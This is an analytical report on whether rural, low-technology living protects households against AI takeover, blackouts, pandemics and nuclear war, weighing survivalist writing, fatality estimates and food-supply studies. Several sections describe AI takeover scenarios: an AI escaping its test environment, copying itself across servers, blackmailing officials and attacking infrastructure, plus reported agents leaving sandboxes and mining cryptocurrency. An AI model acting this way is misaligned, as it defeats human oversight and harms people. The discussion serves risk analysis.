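# Is low-technology rural living a rational response to the risk of catastrophe from AI and robotics?

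## What the proposal is and who makes it

Low-technology rural living means living in the country with little use of grid power, networks, machinery or industrial supplies, and growing much of one's own food. People have long chosen it for religious reasons or for pleasure, and many more have lived that way because they were poor. Some now propose it as protection against AI and robotics. They fear that AI systems will take power from humanity, or will help cause a war, a plague or a long blackout. They think a household with its own land, food and water would fare better than one in a city flat.

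A household that shares the fear and moves to a farm gives up money, work, company and easy access to hospitals every year, whether or not disaster comes. The decision to move should depend on how much likelier the household is to survive there than where it lives now, and on whether a smaller sacrifice would bring most of the same gain. If a catastrophe would kill farmers and city people alike, even a high probability of it is no reason to farm.

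### Three things in one proposal

The proposal joins remoteness, self-sufficiency and low technology, and a household can have any of them without the others.

Remoteness is distance from cities, military targets and crowds. A programmer who lives in a mountain village, works over a satellite link and buys groceries brought in by lorry is remote, but neither self-sufficient nor low-technology. Self-sufficiency is meeting one's needs without outside supply, by simple or advanced means. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Britain and the Pentagon told people to get ready in October* that the Pentagon wants its main bases in the contiguous United States to be able to manage without outside supply for 90 days or more. A base would need a great deal of machinery to do that, and it is one of the most dangerous places to be in a war. A pensioner in a city flat who has no car, computer or smartphone,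 pays in cash and buys bread at the corner shop lives with low technology but is neither remote nor self-sufficient.

Living far from cities helps protect against dangers that spread from populated areas, such as blast, infection and hungry crowds. It doesn't help a rural household that relies on deliveries when the lorries stop. Stored supplies and home production do help then, wherever the house is. Doing without devices protects against harm that arrives through them, such as a hacked car or a phone that reports its owner's movements, but a person without devices may still depend on the local shop. These measures can also conflict. A solar pump and a chest freezer make it much easier for a family to feed itself, but a strict low-technology rule would rule out both.

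### Rawles's warning

The fullest recent statement of the case is SurvivalBlog's *A Brief But Very Serious Word of Warning on AI*, which James Wesley Rawles wrote before the spring of 2026. Rawles is an American survivalist novelist who founded and edits SurvivalBlog, a website on preparing for disaster.

Rawles describes a twelve-day worst case. On the first day, a self-aware AI escapes its developer's test environment. By the fourth, it has copied itself across the world's servers, taken over nearly all surveillance systems and absorbed or eliminated most rival AIs. It then bribes, threatens and blackmails officials, executives and editors, and fakes the news. It loots banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, makes demands of governments, and attacks the infrastructure of nations that refuse, mainly through industrial control systems. It ruins its critics by emptying their bank accounts and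 forging evidence against them. The scenario ends on the twelfth day with a declaration of "world peace" and a global digital currency. Rawles says his timescale may be out by a factor of ten, but he also says the process might take years or only minutes, which is a much wider range.

Nearly everything in the twelve days happens through networks, or through people whom the AI has paid or frightened. There are no robots and no mass killing. Rawles's advice on where to live is consistent with this scenario. He ranks a big-city apartment with everything in it connected to the internet as the worst place, and an off-grid house on a farm or ranch, with gravity-fed spring water and a household that works with its hands, as the best. Because he thought an attempt might come within a year, he told readers to treat the spring and summer of 2026 as "perhaps your last chance" to move to a thinly populated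 farming region far from major cities.

The summer passed without a takeover. This does not refute Rawles, who had said "perhaps", but a family that sold its house in May to meet the deadline turned out not to have needed to hurry. His dates also vary. In a longer essay on SurvivalBlog, he expects the first self-aware AI by 2032. He also has a financial interest in the warning, in which he recommends a relocation book he wrote with his son and a $50 newsletter subscription.

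That longer essay gives a better argument for self-sufficiency than the twelve days do. Rawles expects AIs to pay, persuade or blackmail people into acting as their "hands", so they would not have to wait for robots. Because copies would be running on servers everywhere, he thinks the only remedy would be for people to shut down the power grids and the internet deliberately. He thinks a depression of five or six decades might follow. On this account, a household needs its own food and water largely to survive the effects of that shutdown.

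By the summer of 2026, Rawles was writing about extinction. In a follow-up, SurvivalBlog's *AI*, he puts the odds of human extinction or near-extinction at better than even once an AI turns against humanity, but does not show how he arrived at them. He recommends large stores of food, tanks of fuel and off-grid solar power, which would let a household escape notice and feed those who resist. Stored food would help a household whose bank account was frozen, but it is much less clear how it would help against extinction, and Rawles does not explain.

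He recommends remoteness and self-sufficiency, with low technology mostly in the sense of keeping off the grid and away from connected devices. His farm is not really low-technology, because he wants his readers to own solar panels, stored fuel and communications equipment, all of which come from factories.

### Sixty years of retreats

Rawles urged people to move to the mountains before he cited AI as a reason, and others had done so before him. The American retreat movement began in the 1960s among conservatives and libertarians who expected inflation to wreck the dollar and feared nuclear war with the Soviet Union. From 1967 Harry Browne ran seminars on surviving a monetary collapse, and the architect Don Stephens advised on building and equipping a remote house for that purpose. Stephens popularised the word "retreater" for someone who prepares such a place and goes there when society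 breaks down.

Mel Tappan, who published the *Personal Survival Letter* from 1977, told readers to move before society broke down, and he moved to Rogue River, Oregon. He complained that too many doctors and lawyers had come, and not enough plumbers, electricians or carpenters. Most survivalists could not afford to live at a retreat all year and planned to drive there at the last moment.

Advocates of low-technology rural living feared nuclear war in the early 1980s, the Y2K computer bug in 1999, terrorism after 2001 and a financial collapse after 2007, but the remedy they proposed hardly changed. Perhaps that is because it works against many dangers. People who like the remedy may also keep finding new reasons for it, so we need to check separately whether it helps against each danger.

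The back-to-the-land movement of the 1970s had different motives. Young people, many of them middle-class and opposed to the Vietnam War, left American cities for small farms and communes, often with a copy of Helen and Scott Nearing's *Living the Good Life*. They wanted a simpler and more independent life for its own sake. Motive matters a great deal in judging whether such a move is rational, because someone who enjoys farming benefits every year, while someone who farms only out of fear benefits only if the catastrophe arrives.

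In 2011 Rawles proposed the American Redoubt, a migration of conservative Christians to Idaho, Montana, Wyoming, eastern Oregon and eastern Washington. He chose the region for its sparse population and lack of natural hazards. In 2014 he estimated that the number of migrants was well into the thousands. Newcomers, estate agents and local officials who talked to reporters in 2016 thought it was hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand. Politics and religion drew many of these people, so even the lower figures probably overstate how many moved for fear of a collapse.

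Some technology executives have prepared a more expensive version. Harrison Dupré, in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, lists Mark Zuckerberg's underground space of roughly 5,000 square feet in Hawaii, which Zuckerberg calls a "little shelter", and Peter Thiel's New Zealand passport and large property there. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, water, gas masks and land at Big Sur in California that he could fly to. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly told the company's staff that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI, meaning AI more intelligent than humans in all areas.

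These examples involve remoteness but not low technology, and Altman's plan needs a working aircraft. Rawles treats such shelters as evidence of what insiders know, and the link he calls the most important in his warning leads to an interview titled *Why AI CEOs Are Building Bunkers*. But a billionaire can spend a tiny part of a fortune on a shelter even if it is very unlikely to help, while a family that gives up its income for a farm risks far more of what it has.

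### How far most people go

In the autumn of 2026, ordinary households started buying supplies too. On 22 October the British government launched its "Be Ready" campaign, which urged families to keep three days of water, food and cash. News of the Pentagon's 90-day plan followed within days. Lichtenberg dates the start of the buying to late October, more than two weeks before the technology outages that many people blamed for it.

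It is hard to tell how large the rise was. The most striking figure is in *Doomsday prepping goes mainstream* (Lotz, 2026), where the chief executive of Survival Frog, a shop for emergency food and radios, claimed that sales jumped 450 percent between 27 October and 16 November compared with the weeks before. This is weak evidence because the firm profits from alarm, the claim comes without sales totals, and a small seller can multiply its sales with fairly few customers.

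The warehouse chain Costco is a better gauge, and its reported sales show no spike so far. Its comparable American sales, excluding petrol, grew 8.1 percent in the four weeks to 1 November, the same pace as over the first nine weeks of its financial year. The investment bank Mizuho estimates that growth reached 11 to 12 percent at the end of October and in early November, though early holiday shopping may account for part of that. A Mizuho analyst also found that 21 of the 26 expensive generators on Costco's website were out of stock.

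People bought rice, canned meat, water, batteries, radios and generators, which are supplies for sitting out a bad week at home. Michael Mills, a British researcher who has studied preppers for more than a decade, told Lotz that some people were taking up "lightweight versions" of prepping. Preppers prepare for emergencies well beyond ordinary official advice. Walker (2026) reports in *The internet's latest obsession* that Mills counts people as preppers if they prepare for disasters that last weeks or months, sometimes longer.

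Most preppers also stop short of withdrawal. Mills interviewed preppers in 18 American states. Most expected to fend for themselves for a short or medium period before society recovered, according to the University of Kent's *US ‘prepping’ culture influenced by media and government fears*. They did not think collapse was imminent and were preparing "just in case". People who expect society to recover have good reason to store supplies but little reason to learn to farm without machinery. Interviews like these can show how preppers think, but not how common each view is.

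The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) covered 10,791 adults between February and May 2026. It found that 85 percent said they had at least three days of non-perishable food, and 25 percent had a week or more. Only 4 percent had enough bottled water for three days. Seventeen percent had fruit or vegetables that they grew themselves, down from 19 percent a year earlier. That figure includes people who grow very little, so the share who grow most of what they eat must be far smaller.

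Americans report more preparation. FEMA (2025), the federal emergency agency, found that 81 percent had gathered supplies and 48 percent had made an emergency plan. But few could last more than two weeks without water or power, according to a summary of the agency's 2024 survey in the Pediatric Pandemic Network's *2024 National Preparedness Report*. The website TruePrepper estimates from FEMA's data that there are 25.8 million American preppers. That figure depends on a rough guess, taken from other polls, about how many well-prepared people would accept the label "prepper". A person can also meet its criteria without moving to the countryside. None of these surveys counts the households that have gone to live off the land.

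### What AI systems and robots can do

Some of what alarms Rawles has already happened. At the end of 2026, the leading AI systems work as agents. A user sets a goal, and the system plans the steps, writes and runs software, uses websites and checks its own results. Agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. SurvivalBlog mentions an agent, built by a research team with ties to the Chinese company Alibaba, that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without being asked to. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed cases of agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. No agent is known to have spread across the world's servers and resisted removal, which the second day of Rawles's scenario requires.

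Robots lag behind AI software. Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, tractors steer themselves across large fields, and machines do much of the lifting and sorting in warehouses. People still have to mend power lines in storms and fix pumps in flooded cellars. In a passage that Rawles quotes on SurvivalBlog, Altman said that robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027.

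An AI system that seized power today would therefore need people to keep its power stations and chip factories running, and would have to pay, persuade or threaten them, much as Rawles supposes. How long that dependence lasts affects how safe a remote farm would be and whose jobs go first. Plumbing jobs are less at risk for now than programming jobs. Rawles writes that his youngest son's chances of getting a programming job have fallen sharply since he began his computer science degree.

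### The order of the questions

This report considers AI takeover first because it is the greatest fear behind the move, and if a hostile system would also reach remote farms, that fear gives no reason to move. The proposal seems stronger as a response to power failure, pandemic or nuclear war, since many people would probably survive these and living remotely might affect who does. Even without a disaster, a small farm might help support a family whose work machines have taken over.

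If the farm does protect against some of these dangers, the next question is how much land, stores, skill and labour it requires. Records of subsistence communities, and of town and country during food shortages, give some idea. They also bear on whether a household should go alone or join a group. A family needs all this information before it can compare the farm with a full cellar and a water tank in town, and consider whether leaving does anything about the technology it fears.

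## Would an AI that took control spare remote people?

An AI takeover means that AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against human wishes. Today's systems could not make humanity lose control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Predictions about how a more capable system would treat a remote farm therefore rest on argument and some rough arithmetic, not observation.

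People who have thought about this disagree about whether living remotely would help. Some expect such an AI to kill everybody, wherever they live. Others expect it to leave the last scattered farms alone because finding them would take more effort than it is worth. Some think it wouldn't hunt anyone, but that AI-run industry would eventually take the land or ruin the climate. Others think an AI would keep people alive, whether they live in cities or in the hills.

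A move to the country can change a household's chances only if the AI kills many people and leaves some.

### The case that nobody survives

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) say in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* that a takeover would be total. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Nate Soares is its president. They start from the view that people would, by default, lose control of any superhuman AI they built, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). They compare the resulting conflict to a chess game between a person and a modern program, in which the person never comes close to winning.

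The winner's reasons for killing people who had never resisted are less obvious. One is that the system could use the matter and energy in human bodies, and in the plants, soil and water that keep them alive, for something else. Another is that people who have built one AI might build a second, which would be a real rival. Soares had already argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a system truly indifferent to sentient life would end up destroying all of it.

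If this is right, storing food is useless. A system that plans much better than people do would hide its plans until it could not lose, so it would already have won by the time the shops ran out of food. If it started a war and some rural people survived, the AI would still be there and could attack them later.

But the argument assumes that the AI would be far more capable than its opponents. A Lawfare review calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with other goals would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. The last two matter most for a farmer. A system only slightly more capable than its opponents might try to take control too early and fail, or win only after a long and bloody struggle.

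In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt thinks weaker AIs would probably kill a larger share of people while taking over, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning otherwise. He adds that failed takeover attempts could also kill many. An AI strong enough to make resistance hopeless could take power while killing few people and decide later what to do with the rest. So killing that leaves survivors, where living on a farm might help, seems more likely to come from a moderately powerful AI than from the overwhelmingly powerful one that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

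### Why the last farms are hard to reach

RAND, an American policy research organisation, studied in 2025 whether AI could kill every human being, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

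They looked at nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate. The team expected some people to survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought a combination of engineered diseases might kill nearly everyone, but some communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to find a way to reach them. Scattered people would be hard to kill by war or disease, but not by heating the climate, because some industrial gases trap so much more heat than carbon dioxide that enough of them would leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

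RAND's result is more reassuring about the survival of the species than about the survival of any one family. If 800,000 people out of eight billion survive, the average person has a one in ten thousand chance of being among them. A family in an isolated community would have far better odds if it had cut itself off before the disease arrived. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* also reports that the team could not rule out extinction through disease, and that an attacker might combine several methods so that none had to be perfect.

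Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reach a similar point by tracing the steps by which harm from AI might spread and asking what could stop it at each one. People live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so an AI that wrecked the world's institutions would need some further way to kill everyone who was left. They give no probabilities. They also point out that survivors may later die out, because a population needs enough members to reproduce and conditions that can sustain it. One rural family would not meet both requirements by itself.

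Some people hope that an AI with a purpose of its own would leave remote groups alone because they are hard to find. They reason that it would weigh the effort of finding each remaining group against the danger the group posed or the resources it held. A family with hoes and a spring could not build a rival AI, as engineers in San Francisco might, and the AI would gain little by clearing the family's land if the land held no useful minerals. This is the only argument here that favours low technology itself, because having no computers or transmitters makes the family harmless and hard to notice.

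It is also hard to reconcile with Rawles's advice to feed people who resist, since the AI would have a reason to look for a household that supplies a resistance.

Remote people may soon become easier to find. Fields, roofs and smoke are visible from the air, and each new satellite or drone makes searching easier. The AI would also have no deadline. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, makes this objection to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Conquerors seldom need to kill most of the people they conquer. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. Once an AI had control, the group argues, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

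That is a good reply to RAND, whose team mostly asked how hard it would be to kill everyone with a particular weapon. But the Dutch example also weakens the case for moving, because nearly everyone in the Netherlands survived the surrender, in the towns as well as on the farms. If an AI takes power by a show of force, a city household will probably survive the takeover too, and what happens afterwards depends on how the AI uses its power.

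### Industry that never looks for anyone

An AI could kill remote people without knowing they were there. Greenblatt thinks this would happen by default if AIs held all the power and had no motive to keep humans alive. Their factories, mines and power plants would keep growing until they had heated the oceans, used up the living world for energy and material, or taken the Earth apart. Remote families would die when their crops failed, even if no drone had ever found them.

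In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe two AI systems that become a government after a global war. The survivors lead pleasant, well-entertained lives under it while the systems build a large fleet of robots that can run the economy without human help. Once the systems no longer need people, they harvest plants, animals and humans as fuel and building material. The story is an illustration, with no estimate of its likelihood, but its order of events is plausible: people lose control first and die later, when the economy can run without them.

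*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, who put human extinction 10 to 20 years away and an irrecoverable loss of control only 1 to 5 years away. On those figures, people might live for another decade or so after losing control. A parent would value those years highly, but living in the country would not add to them unless shops stopped selling food. In that case, a household that grew its own would have a real advantage.

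An AI that needed sunlight, cooling water or ore might build in a sparsely populated valley long before it had any reason to demolish a suburb. Builders of mines, solar farms and data centres already look for cheap land with few neighbours, as do families who want to get away from cities.

### What a little care would buy

In this debate, caring means only that an AI gives human survival some weight in its decisions. Greenblatt argues that very little weight would be enough for an AI to spare people, because keeping them alive would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the delay would lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space.

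He guesses that there is an 85 percent chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to spare people. Training might leave it with some regard for them, or somebody else, such as aliens it expected to meet, might reward it for sparing them. He then allows a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough, for example because rival AIs were racing each other and none could slow down without falling behind. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a roughly 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After some further adjustments, he estimates that if an AI has taken over, there is about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity and about a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

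In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, readers disputed the inference that an AI that cared slightly about humans would spend a slight share of its resources on them. One wrote that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending one percent of the fruit budget on apples. If saving the Earth meant giving up a whole galaxy, an AI with a mild preference for human survival may still prefer to use the galaxy for something else. Greenblatt replied that by slight care he meant a willingness to actually make small sacrifices, and that even people who try to maximise the total good would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

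The dispute is about what motives training will produce in systems that nobody has built yet, and human habits are weak evidence about this. Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic in the same discussion, raising his estimate of the chance that rapid industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something as bad to them, to about 35 percent.

Even if an AI that took control cared about human lives, that would be no reason to farm, because it would value the lives of people in flats as well. It also might not leave people where they were. Greenblatt notes that keeping humans in a shelter while destroying the natural world would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth, so a farmer might survive but lose the farm. If the AI had to gather people up to save them, it might miss a family that had worked hard to hide.

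Slight concern for people would not protect them during the takeover itself, either. If killing millions made victory more certain, an AI willing to give up only a billionth of its resources to spare people would still kill them.

### Who keeps the power stations running

An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity, because people run the power stations. Vermeer's team therefore counted the ability to keep running without human support among the four things an AI would need to cause extinction. The others were the aim of causing it, control of the physical systems that could do it, and the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing.

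Samuel Butler, the English novelist, suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines that idea with a mathematical model of two populations. In the model, AI systems that share software or hardware sometimes fail together, and people help restore them. If people mainly restore the systems that have served them well, helpful systems become more common. The advantage disappears when people are bad at telling which systems have helped, or when the systems become good enough at restoring themselves.

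Under the assumptions of Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems that cannot restore themselves never drive the human population to zero. As the population falls, fewer people are left to repair the systems, so they also decline and do less harm. If AI can grow without people, a falling population no longer limits the harm it does, and the population can fall to zero.

An AI's dependence on human workers would protect the population as a whole, but not every person in it. The AI would need electricians, chip makers and plant operators, along with the people who feed and treat them. It would have no use for a family that grows its own food and sells nothing. If supplies ran short while the dependence lasted, the AI might supply an industrial city and let the countryside go without, so a power engineer in the city could be safer than a subsistence farmer.

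Robots that could do the repair work people still do, and build more robots, would remove an AI's reason to keep the engineer alive. People who expect extinction often reply that an AI would need only enough robots to start a factory, which could then make the rest. If so, the AI might not depend on people for long, though the first factory would still need parts and power from an economy that people run.

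Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, worry that if people have bought millions of robots that can walk, drive and handle tools, an AI or a hostile state might take control of many of them through a shared software flaw. They add that trained people might then be scarce, because robots would have taken over much of the repair work. Society would be losing the skills it needed to recover at the same time as AI stopped needing people. Among other remedies, they favour specialised robots over general ones, since a machine that can only pick strawberries could not help run a power station.

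Robots would also make it easier to search the hills and quicker to build over them. A remote farm is therefore best protected while AI still needs human labor, but that is also when an AI has most reason to avoid mass killing anywhere, so a patient system would wait. In the discussion of his notes about *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of how AI might develop, Greenblatt says the AIs in that story would have gained nothing by killing large numbers of people early on, since this would have risked a stronger human response when they could keep building up power instead. Mass killing before capable robots exist would more likely come from a mistake, a failed attempt or an AI in a hurry.

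### How much a move could add

The value of moving, as protection against takeover, is the product of three numbers:

**Gain from moving = P(takeover) × P(partial killing given takeover) × gain in survival**

Partial killing means that many people die and many survive. The last term is the household's chance of surviving in that case if it lives on the farm, minus its chance if it lives in town.

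Greenblatt's estimates help with the middle term. He puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent if an AI takes over. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average, so expected deaths after a takeover are about half of everyone now alive. He does not say how often a takeover would kill some people and spare others, but one division that fits his totals is a 25 percent chance that everyone dies, a 50 percent chance that half do, and a 25 percent chance that hardly anyone does.

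Suppose a household in a town faces a 10 percent chance of AI takeover during the years it would spend on a farm, and a takeover has a 50 percent chance of leading to partial killing, in which some people die but not everyone. If that happens, assume each member would have a 50 percent chance of dying in town. Half of this danger comes from things that would also reach the farm, such as deliberate attack on the whole region or a ruined climate. The other half comes from infection, fighting and hunger, and the farm prevents two-fifths of that. Moving would then lower each member's chance of dying from 50 to 40 percent. The chance that moving saves a given member is therefore 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

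All of these inputs are guesses, so it is worth changing them.

| Assumption | P(takeover) | P(partial killing given takeover) | Gain in survival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10% | 50% | 10 points | 1 in 200 |
| The farm protects much better | 10% | 50% | 30 points | 3 in 200 |
| Takeover is likely and almost always kills everyone | 50% | 2% | 10 points | 1 in 1,000 |
| The AI supplies its workers and neglects everyone else | 10% | 50% | −5 points | a loss of 1 in 400 |

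The third row roughly describes someone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, though the 2 percent is an assumption, not their figure. That person thinks takeover is five times as likely as in the first example but gains only a fifth as much from the farm. Being more afraid of AI does not by itself strengthen the case for moving. The household has to believe that takeover is fairly likely, that it would leave many people alive, and that those people would mostly be in places like the farm.

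Greenblatt calls his estimates low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, and his definitions don't suit a family's decision well. He counts as extinction any AI takeover that kills the last human within 300 years, which could be long after the household's grandchildren have died of old age. He also counts some forced changes to people's minds as deaths. A fall in the middle term from 50 percent to 2 percent cuts the value of moving by a factor of 25, so disagreement about the figures matters for this decision. Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreement should not much affect what people do, which may be true of most other decisions about AI.

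The 10-point gain in the example comes entirely from avoiding infection, fighting and hunger. A household could face any of those without an AI takeover.

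## Power failure, pandemic and nuclear war: what distance protects against

AI could help cause a long blackout, a pandemic or a nuclear war without taking control of anything. Criminals or a hostile state could use it to break into the systems that run a power grid. It could help somebody design a more dangerous virus. Governments that let software judge whether missiles are coming could start a war by mistake.

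Remoteness, self-sufficiency and low technology help to very different degrees against these dangers, and sometimes one of them makes things worse.

### The outages of November 2026

On 11 November 2026 Microsoft's email and office software failed around the world. Two days later a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such halt in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase's payments ran late on the 16th. On the 17th some of Apple's services went down, and so did a network that the National Security Agency uses for classified messages.

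Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) collected the explanations in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Most were faulty updates, software bugs and maintenance. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI had not caused the failure. AI did contribute indirectly to the NSA's trouble. It had helped find flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and the director of national intelligence said some of the agency's systems did not restart properly after staff patched them.

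The top US intelligence official said the disruptions were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, 2026, *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*). That finding relies heavily on organisations investigating themselves. The federal board that used to examine major cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025 (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*). Still, nobody has produced evidence that hackers caused any of these failures.

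None of them was a power cut, and most ended within a day. Some cash and a few days' food were enough to protect a household, wherever it was.

Such failures can spread because electricity, transport, banking and hospitals depend on one another. But Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming that they will, since spare equipment, other suppliers and manual procedures can contain the damage. A blackout that lasted for months would strain those defences far more.

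### How farming fails without electricity

Joshua Pearce, a professor at Western University in Canada who studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, argues in *Eight ways to feed ourselves if rogue AI destroys modern agriculture* (2026) that a long disruption of the grid would be a straightforward way for a hostile AI to attack humanity. The Conversation published his article on 7 October 2026. A reprint on the Danish website Økologisk Nu, *Here are eight ways we can feed ourselves* (2026), describes how farming would break down.

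His account begins with fuel. Depots and filling stations use electric pumps, so tractors and harvesters would stop within days or weeks, depending on how much fuel each farmer had stored. Pigs and poultry in closed sheds could die even sooner without fans to cool them, and in hot weather the losses would begin within hours. Milk, meat and vegetables would spoil within days without refrigeration. Crops that need pumped water would then suffer, though rain and gravity-fed channels would keep others alive. Any grain harvested damp could become mouldy and poisonous without powered dryers.

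Manufactured nitrogen fertiliser, which feeds about half the world's population, would have run out by the next growing season. Pearce expects yields to fall by roughly 30 to 50 percent as the soil loses nitrogen. Many mills and slaughterhouses run entirely on electricity, so people could go hungry even where wheat and cattle are plentiful. Without rail signals, lorries or electronic payments, farmers could sell only to people nearby.

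A small farm with grazing animals, hand tools and enough rain would escape most of the early failures. Pearce thinks small farming communities would do best, but expects their yields to fall to early-1900s levels. Many would have trouble getting seed, because hybrid varieties do not breed true and farmers buy new seed every year. Veterinary medicines and spare parts would also become scarce, which would affect even the Amish, who already do without much modern machinery.

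A family that moves to the country but farms with a diesel tractor, an electric well pump and bought fertiliser would have most of the same problems as its neighbours.

### How much food would be left

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated how much harvests of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans would shrink if electricity failed worldwide. These crops supply 57 percent of the calories people eat. The researchers fitted a statistical model to differences in yield between places that use more or less fertiliser, pesticide, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil. They then used it to predict yields with those inputs reduced or removed.

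They assume that in the first year farmers still have fuel and about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides, but no powered irrigation. From the second year, farmers have no fuel, manufactured fertiliser or pesticides, and cattle pull the ploughs and supply the only manure.

| Crop | Yield lost in the first year | Yield lost once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
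| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybeans do fairly well at first because they can take nitrogen from the air, but their yields fall sharply when the machines stop. Yield losses are also larger where farming is more industrial. Africa loses about 26 percent on average, while North America and Oceania lose almost 48 percent in the second phase. In parts of Central Europe the loss could reach 75 percent.

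The real losses would probably be larger. The model's estimate of yields without machines is based partly on places where people already farm that way and have suitable seed, working animals and the necessary skills. A maize grower in Iowa who lost diesel and fertiliser would have few of these. An older published estimate put the fall at 60 percent.

When supplies stop, low-input farms lose a smaller share of their harvest largely because they produce less to begin with. Suppose one farm harvests eight tonnes of wheat per hectare with fertiliser and machinery, and another harvests two tonnes without them. If the first farm loses half its yield, it still produces twice as much per hectare as the second. A household that gives up industrial inputs now cannot lose them later, but it accepts a poor harvest every year.

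The two accounts disagree about how long tractors would keep running. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that the world's above-ground diesel stocks would cover about 1.3 years of farming's normal demand for oil products, so they assume tractors would run for the first year. In Pearce's account, tractors stop within weeks because the pumps have no power. Both could be right, since farmers can't use stored diesel until someone gets it out of the depot and delivers it. If people managed that with generators or hand pumps, ordinary farmers would have about a year to build wagons and learn to work with animals, which would shrink the advantage of a family that had learned earlier.

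If half the harvest were lost, far fewer than half of humanity could starve, because people could eat the large amount of edible grain that now goes to livestock, fuel and alcohol. The crops used for alcohol in the United States alone could feed 425 million people for a year, according to Økologisk Nu. *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled* considers similar measures, along with cutting waste. Most of these measures depend on transporting food to the people who need it. If governments could do that, many people in towns would eat too.

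The harm from a power failure depends greatly on how long it lasts. Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) modelled five linked kinds of infrastructure in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, using Venezuela's 2019 blackouts as a case study. They found that a cyberattack on the American grid could seriously disrupt food supplies, but that sharing food fairly might prevent famine. A year-long recovery from an electromagnetic pulse could bring widespread famine. A nuclear weapon exploded high in the atmosphere produces such a pulse, which can damage electronics across a continent. Manufacturers currently need one to two years to make a large replacement transformer.

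A farm's own food is therefore most useful in a blackout that outlasts stored food and affects too wide an area for outsiders to send help.

### Remote households in Puerto Rico

Hurricane Maria cut off electricity across Puerto Rico in September 2017. Some people waited 328 days for it to return, the longest blackout in American history according to *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico*. Maria was much milder than a worldwide loss of power would be, because food and aid could still come from outside, but it gives some evidence about what happens to remote households when services fail for months.

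Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, surveyed 3,299 households in early 2018. They divided districts into eight groups by travel time to the nearest city of at least 50,000 people. Between the hurricane and the end of December 2017, households went an average of 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage. More remote households tended to go without these services for longer. In the most remote group, 83 percent had no electricity for the entire 102 days.

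The survey implied about 4,645 more deaths than usual in those 102 days, with a range from 793 to 8,498. The official count at the time was 64. Families attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care. Some patients could not get medicines, and others had breathing equipment that needed electricity. The generators at San Jorge Children's Hospital ran out of diesel several times a week.

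Death rates were not clearly higher among people in remote areas, even though they waited longer for services. This is only weak reassurance, because the survey recorded just 38 deaths after the hurricane, an average of fewer than five in each of the eight groups, and could easily have missed a real difference. It also missed people who had lived alone and died, because nobody was left in the house to answer. That omission matters to anyone thinking of living alone on a remote farm.

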